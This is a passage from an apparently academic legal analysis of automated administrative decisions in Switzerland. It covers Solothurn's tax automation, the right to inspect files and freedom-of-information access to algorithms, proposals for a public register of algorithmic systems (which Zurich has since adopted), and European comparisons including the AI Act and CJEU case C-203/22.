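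Solothurn's cantonal government (Regierungsrat) explains the procedure in *Einführung Steuerverordnung Nr. 24* (2024). The system first checks each return against fixed rules and issues the assessment if the return violates none. The rules can also correct clear errors, for example by removing a deduction that does not exist in law or adding one the taxpayer forgot. If a return violates a rule, a machine learning module estimates how likely a specialist would be to accept the taxpayer's figures without correction. If the estimate is above a threshold set by the tax office, the system issues the assessment automatically. Otherwise, an official examines the return. Some cases, such as those of self-employed people, are never eligible for automation.

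The division of labour makes sense given Braun Binder's concerns about reasons. The learned model only determines whether a person looks at the return and does not change any figure in it. Every correction follows from a written rule, which the office can name and the taxpayer can check.

However, the Kanton Solothurn's tax ordinance, *Steuerverordnung Nr. 24* (2024), also allows automated rulings to depart from the tax return to the taxpayer's disadvantage. Neither § 148bis nor the ordinance provides for a free-text field that would send the case to an official. A taxpayer may therefore first learn from the ruling that a deduction was refused.

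The canton relies on the objection instead. In *Teilrevision des Gesetzes über die Staats- und Gemeindesteuern 2024 und 2025*, its message on the revision, the Regierungsrat des Kantons Solothurn (2024) conceded that full automation restricts taxpayers' procedural rights and therefore needs a basis in statute. Taxpayers have 30 days to object. An employee must then examine the assessment, and the office may not process objections automatically. This procedure satisfies the exception that Braun Binder accepted in 2019. A free-text field would still be an easy improvement, since taxpayers often know in advance which deductions are unusual.

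The statute requires more labelling than Art. 21. When the tax office asks people to file a return, it must tell them that it may use the systems and how they work. It must also mark every assessment made "with the help of" such systems. This wording includes partly automated rulings, as Braun Binder wanted. But because every return passes through the fixed rules, every assessment might then carry the same notice. The ordinance requires a notice only if the system made the assessment without further examination. That makes the notice more informative, but it leaves out people whose return an official examined because the model had picked it out. An ordinance cannot narrow a statute, so the office would be safer with two different notices.

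To catch errors, an employee must assess each taxpayer's return from time to time, even if it qualifies for automation. This matters for people who overpay without noticing and so never object. The office also trains its staff and has its own specialists check random samples, but the ordinance does not require the outside analysis that Braun Binder and Obrecht recommend.

The canton of Zurich has been more hesitant. In May 2025 its government, the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, stated in *Anfrage (Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz im Steuerwesen)* (2025) that the tax office used rule-based aids but no machine learning in its decisions. Six months later, four members of the cantonal parliament from four parties asked for a statute that would allow automated assessments. Their motion, *Automatisierte Prüfung und Veranlagung im Steuerwesen* (Biber, Yuste and colleagues, 2025), would give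 taxpayers more than Solothurn does in one respect. If an automated assessment departed from the return, it would have to include brief reasons and name a responsible contact person, and a human would have to write a fuller explanation on request. A taxpayer could then learn why the office had departed from her return before deciding whether to object, if the explanation arrived before the deadline.

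## Must the state disclose its algorithms and source code?

Reasons and a hearing help the person whose case an authority is deciding, but they do not necessarily show her the program. Nor do they help a journalist who wants to know how the program treats everyone else. Swiss federal law offers three ways to obtain information about the program: a party can inspect the file of her own case, anyone can request official documents, and an authority can publish information on its own initiative.

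### What a party finds in her file

Under Art. 26 APA, a party may see the submissions and statements in her case, all documents that serve as evidence, and copies of rulings already issued. Suppose a federal office refuses Ms Rossi a childcare subsidy because a program gave her 81 points. If the office used the score sheet as evidence, she may see it. She will probably not find the formula that produced the score, because nobody has put it in her file.

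Braun Binder's 2019 article and her paper with Obrecht on registers do not discuss file inspection. The register paper only mentions that people directly affected may have individual means of control, or may still need them. Braun Binder and Thouvenin come closer to the topic in their 2024 talk. When people have trouble proving what an AI system did, they suggest using procedural duties to produce documents and, in some situations, reversing the burden of proof. They do not say whether a formula or source code is part of an administrative case file.

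In cases about human work, the Federal Supreme Court lets authorities withhold papers that serve only to form their own opinion, but not in-house expert reports on disputed facts. A score that estimates whether Ms Rossi misstated her income is more like an expert report. She would therefore have good grounds to ask how the program arrived at 81, much as a driver can ask how a laboratory measured the alcohol in his blood. The office could answer that the program serves all applicants and so does not belong to any single case. This is a fair reason to withhold the complete source code, but a weak one to withhold the list of points.

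Art. 27 allows an authority to refuse inspection to protect essential public or private interests or an ongoing official investigation. A supplier's trade secrets could count as such a private interest. The authority may withhold only the documents that need protection. Under Art. 28, it may use a withheld document against a party only if it tells her the essential content and lets her respond. If this rule applies to algorithms, an office that relies on a secret formula would have to describe its essential content. Ms Rossi would then get most of what she needs without the office publishing anything.

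### What anyone may request

The federal Freedom of Information Act entitles anyone to see official documents without giving a reason. The APA, not this act, governs a party's inspection of her file in first-instance proceedings. Cantons draw similar lines. According to the notes on Kanton Zürich's *Vorentwurf zum Gesetz über die Information und den Datenschutz (IDG)*, a preliminary draft of the canton's new information law, procedural law governs inspection during a formal administrative case, and the information law applies once the case has closed.

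The federal Act covers information on any medium that an authority holds and that concerns a public task, so source code can be an official document. But if a supplier runs the program on its own servers and has never handed over the code, the authority has no code to release. The Act also protects business secrets, security and the success of specific official measures, and it leaves secrecy rules in other statutes intact. A request is therefore more likely to produce a manual, a contract or a test report than the code of a fraud detection program.

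Braun Binder and Obrecht's main criticism is that the Act only requires authorities to respond to requests, and people who have never heard of a program will not ask for its manual. They also note that it is often unclear where authorities use such systems.

### The proposal for a public register

Braun Binder and Obrecht want authorities to list their algorithmic decision systems in a register that anyone can consult at any time. Its main purpose is to maintain trust between the state and the population. They also expect it to make authorities check themselves more carefully and to save staff from answering the same questions repeatedly.

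Each entry would contain:

- a plain-language overview of how the system works, how the authority uses it and what effects it has, with further documents for experts
- the body responsible for the system throughout its life, with contact details
- the area of use and its legal basis
- the type and origin of the data, including any data used to train and test the system
- the logic of the algorithm, and whether it is rule-based, data-based or both
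- an impact assessment that names the risks, and the methods used to prevent discrimination
- how far humans can and do supervise the system, and what skills they need for this
- the dates on which the authority created and revised the entry

The register would name only categories of data, not individual records. In their talk, Braun Binder and Thouvenin also exclude systems for auxiliary administrative tasks, so a spreadsheet that adds up deductions would not be listed unless its output influences a ruling.

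These entries alone cannot expose discrimination, which is one of the hoped-for benefits of transparency. Braun Binder and Obrecht write that transparency can do this because people can compare cases that the same system has processed. From an entry on the childcare program, a researcher would learn that it uses the number of employers in a year. She would still need results broken down by nationality to find out whether it refuses foreign parents more often. She could learn from the register where to look and whom to ask, but the authority would also have to publish those figures.

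Authorities may already keep a register voluntarily under their general duty to inform the public. Braun Binder and Obrecht consider this insufficient because voluntary registers have no common structure, may be scattered over many websites and can omit systems without anyone noticing. They therefore want a statute that requires a register and settles the main points, leaving the details to an ordinance. Braun Binder and Thouvenin suggest that the federal data protection commissioner could keep the register.

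The choice of statute depends mainly on which bodies each one binds. The federal law on electronic means for official tasks (EMBAG) deals specifically with digitisation, but in principle it applies only to the central federal administration. The government can extend it to other bodies, though mainly in particular respects. Braun Binder and Obrecht prefer the Data Protection Act because it covers all federal bodies that perform a public task. Art. 56 of that Act also already provides for a register of these bodies' data processing activities.

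This is a sensible choice, but it has a drawback they do not discuss. The revised Data Protection Act protects only natural persons. Systems that decide on subsidies for companies also affect rights and duties, so the new provision would have to state expressly that it covers them. Cantonal and communal offices follow cantonal data protection law, so a federal register would also leave out most of the offices that assess taxes or grant subsidies.

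### Source code and the Titanic network

Braun Binder and Obrecht do not think authorities must publish source code. Authorities could disclose it to selected experts or provide it when needed. The public would learn the system's logic and main features.

Bernstein and Braun Binder's 2025 slides include a small example that supports their view that publication alone may explain little. Bernstein shows a neural network that predicts whether someone on the *Titanic* survived. It uses only class (first, second, third or crew), age (adult or child) and sex. The data cover 2,201 people. Under the heading "Transparency?", he prints all 68 numbers in the finished network.

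The network has six nodes between input and output. Each node multiplies the features by its own weights, adds the results and a fixed number, and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. The output step weights these six values and converts their sum into a probability of survival. Node 3 has a weight of 5.963 for third class and −2.546 for women, and a high value from this node strongly reduces the chance of survival. A patient reader can guess that the node picks out people in third class, especially men. Node 5 responds mainly to second class and crew, a combination that is hard to interpret.

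Even a reader willing to do the arithmetic can't tell from the printed weights alone what the network predicts. For a girl in third class, entering 1 for each feature that applies to her and 0 for the others gives a 55% chance of survival, so the network predicts that she survives. Entering −1 instead of 0, another common convention, gives 43%, so the network predicts that she dies. The slide does not specify the convention. The second is probably right because its result is closer to the historical figures (14 of the 31 girls in third class survived).

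The source code would settle this question, but it would contain nothing about who survived, because what the network has learned is stored in the weights. An expert therefore needs both the code and the weights, and preferably a working copy of the system. With the second convention, a woman in first class has a 97% chance of survival and a man in first class only 29%. That comparison explains more than the 68 numbers. An expert could also try all 16 combinations of class, age and sex in this network, but trying every combination is impossible for a system with hundreds of features.

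### Why outsiders may still need the code

The position is less convincing for rule-based programs, where the code contains the rule that the authority actually applies. Suppose the rule-based childcare program rounds incomes to the nearest thousand before comparing them with the limit. A family with 59,600 francs would then be treated as having 60,000 and get nothing. The register entry might describe the program as checking whether income is below 60,000 francs, and officials might believe this too. Someone who reads the code could find the mistake before it affects anyone.

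Switzerland has seen a more serious case in electronic voting. Swiss Post released the source code of its new system in 2019, and the researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found a flaw in the mathematical proof meant to show that nobody had altered the votes. An insider could have changed votes and still produced a proof that passed the check. Neither a plain-language description nor a sample of ordinary results would have revealed the flaw. Although voting software does not issue rulings, the case shows that outsiders can find serious errors in code that its makers have already checked.

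Giving the code to selected experts partly answers this objection, especially where publication would endanger security. But Braun Binder and Obrecht do not say who would select the experts or whether they could publish their findings. If the authority chose them and could keep their report secret, the public would mostly have to take the authority's word that nothing was wrong. It would be better for a court or the data protection commissioner to appoint them.

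For some software, federal law already requires more disclosure than the register paper proposes. Since 2024, Art. 9 EMBAG has required the federal authorities subject to that Act to publish the source code of software they develop or commission, unless third-party rights or security reasons prevent it. Braun Binder and Obrecht discuss EMBAG as a possible place for the rules on the register but do not mention this provision. Art. 9 would cover a benefits calculator written for a federal office, but generally not a standard product bought from a supplier who keeps the rights.

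### Secrecy in tax controls

The best argument for secrecy applies to programs that decide which cases to check. If taxpayers knew that the tax office never examined work expenses below 900 francs, many would claim 890. Section 88 of the German Tax Code forbids publishing details of the tax offices' risk management systems if doing so could endanger uniform and lawful taxation.

Braun Binder discusses these systems in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, which she cites in her 2019 article. There she writes that one can assume they rely on AI. Even a specialist had to assume this, which suggests how little outsiders know about the systems. The article does not discuss whether the secrecy is justified.

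German law partly compensates for this secrecy. The systems must select enough cases at random for officials to examine, officials must be able to pick out cases themselves, and the tax authorities must review the systems regularly. Random selection is particularly useful because it reveals errors in returns that the systems classify as safe. But the tax administration carries out all these checks itself.

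The argument justifies hiding only the thresholds and exact weights of a selection program. It does not justify hiding that the program exists, what kinds of data it uses or who is responsible for it, since knowing this hardly helps anyone cheat. It also does not apply to the part of a program that calculates the tax, because taxpayers are entitled to know those rules anyway. A register could therefore include tax systems if it left out a few sensitive details.

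### From the Zurich study to a register duty

The Canton of Zurich commissioned Braun Binder and AlgorithmWatch to study what helps and what hinders the use of AI in its administration, according to the University of Basel's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Public Administration*. The resulting 100-page report by Braun Binder, Spielkamp and colleagues (2021), *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung*, recommended a public register of all algorithmic decision systems, checklists for assessing their effects, and an ethical triage to separate harmless systems from potentially risky ones.

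Three members of the cantonal parliament asked the government, the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, what it would do about these recommendations. It replied in *Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung des Kantons Zürich* (2021) that it planned no concrete steps, because learning systems were still rare and played no part in formal administrative proceedings. But it welcomed independent scrutiny based on open government data, for instance by researchers, and saw no reason to exempt decision systems from this.

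The answer also shows why a register would be useful. The members had complained that nobody could tell which offices used such systems. In response, the government named a rule-based "payout robot" at the unemployment fund, a model that helped find implausible vote counts, police tools for sorting large amounts of data, and a staff planning system at the migration office. The government produced this list only because of a parliamentary question, and nothing obliged it to keep the list up to date.

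The canton first used the study's checklists in a pilot project, which Ruiz Palmero, Stadler and colleagues (2023) describe in *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung*. Each week, the State Chancellery receives 10 to 15 motions and questions from the cantonal parliament and forwards them to the responsible department. The team trained a model on past assignments and combined it with a program that compared a motion's text with each department's tasks. An official would use the system's suggestions but decide which department was responsible.

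Using the triage checklist, the team classified the project as low-risk. It affected no individual's rights, and the worst likely outcome was that a motion went to the wrong department and arrived somewhat late. Under a second checklist, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, the project needed no transparency report. Both results seem right, but the team had deliberately chosen a harmless application, so the pilot could not show whether the checklists would identify a dangerous one.

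One of the team's answers also raises doubts about self-assessment. Ruiz Palmero and colleagues wrote that the system provided a set of rules based on logical values and did not rest on a statistical model of human behaviour. Yet part of it had learned from earlier decisions by staff, which is hard to reconcile with that description. If this was a mistake, it did no harm here, but in a program that selects benefit claims for investigation, the same answer might lead an office to skip a report it ought to write.

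On 23 March 2026, the cantonal parliament voted 153 to 24 to adopt a completely revised information and data protection act that includes the register. According to the data law website datenrecht.ch, every public body must keep a public list of the algorithmic decision systems it uses if they can affect fundamental rights. A possible violation is enough to trigger this duty, which covers both rule-based and learning systems. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights whenever they use such systems.

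This is close to what Braun Binder and Obrecht proposed, but it also obliges municipalities to take part. The Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich wants to regulate the details in a separate ordinance, and in April 2026 it authorised a consultation on the draft (*Verordnung über die Information und den Datenschutz (Totalrevision)*, 2026). The draft determines who keeps the register and what it must contain. The government also plans rules on open-source software for the cantonal administration, following a motion modelled on Art. 9 EMBAG. When datenrecht.ch reported on the new act, the act had no date of entry into force, and the website considered mid-2027 likely.

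In October 2023, a parliamentary committee in Basel-Stadt asked the cantonal parliament, the Grosser Rat, for a similar register that would also cover systems the administration is still experimenting with. Critics could then comment before an office has spent its budget and reorganised its work around a program.

### Federal plans and the European comparison

At the federal level, members of the National Council called for a register of the federal administration's systems in 2021 and again in 2023. The federal Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence has published a database of AI projects, but this falls short of the comprehensive statutory duty that Braun Binder and Obrecht want. The existing register under the Data Protection Act is not a substitute, because it records the purposes and categories of data processing but not a system's logic or human oversight.

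The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Switzerland signed in March 2025, provides a new opportunity. In February 2025, the Federal Council, the national government, decided to ratify it and asked for a draft bill by the end of 2026 that would cover transparency, among other subjects. Art. 14 of the convention requires that people get enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed" by systems that can significantly affect human rights. This includes partly automated rulings, which the labelling duty in Swiss data protection law does not cover. States have much freedom in how they meet this requirement, so the convention does not by itself require a public register.

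The EU gives individuals more specific rights. Under Art. 86 of the AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, even if an official made the final decision. Swiss law already requires authorities to give reasons for a ruling, whatever tool they used, so a similar right in Switzerland would mainly add the explanation of the system's role.

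In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment (C-203/22). The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might help. If the agency claimed that the information contained trade secrets, it had to submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the interests on both sides.

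This judgment supports Braun Binder and Obrecht's view that most people need an explanation more than they need code. It also improves on their idea of selected experts, because an independent body decides what remains secret. Swiss courts need not follow the judgment, but Swiss law has a similar provision. Under Art. 25 of the Data Protection Act, a person can ask for the logic behind an automated individual decision. That right, too, applies only to fully automated decisions.
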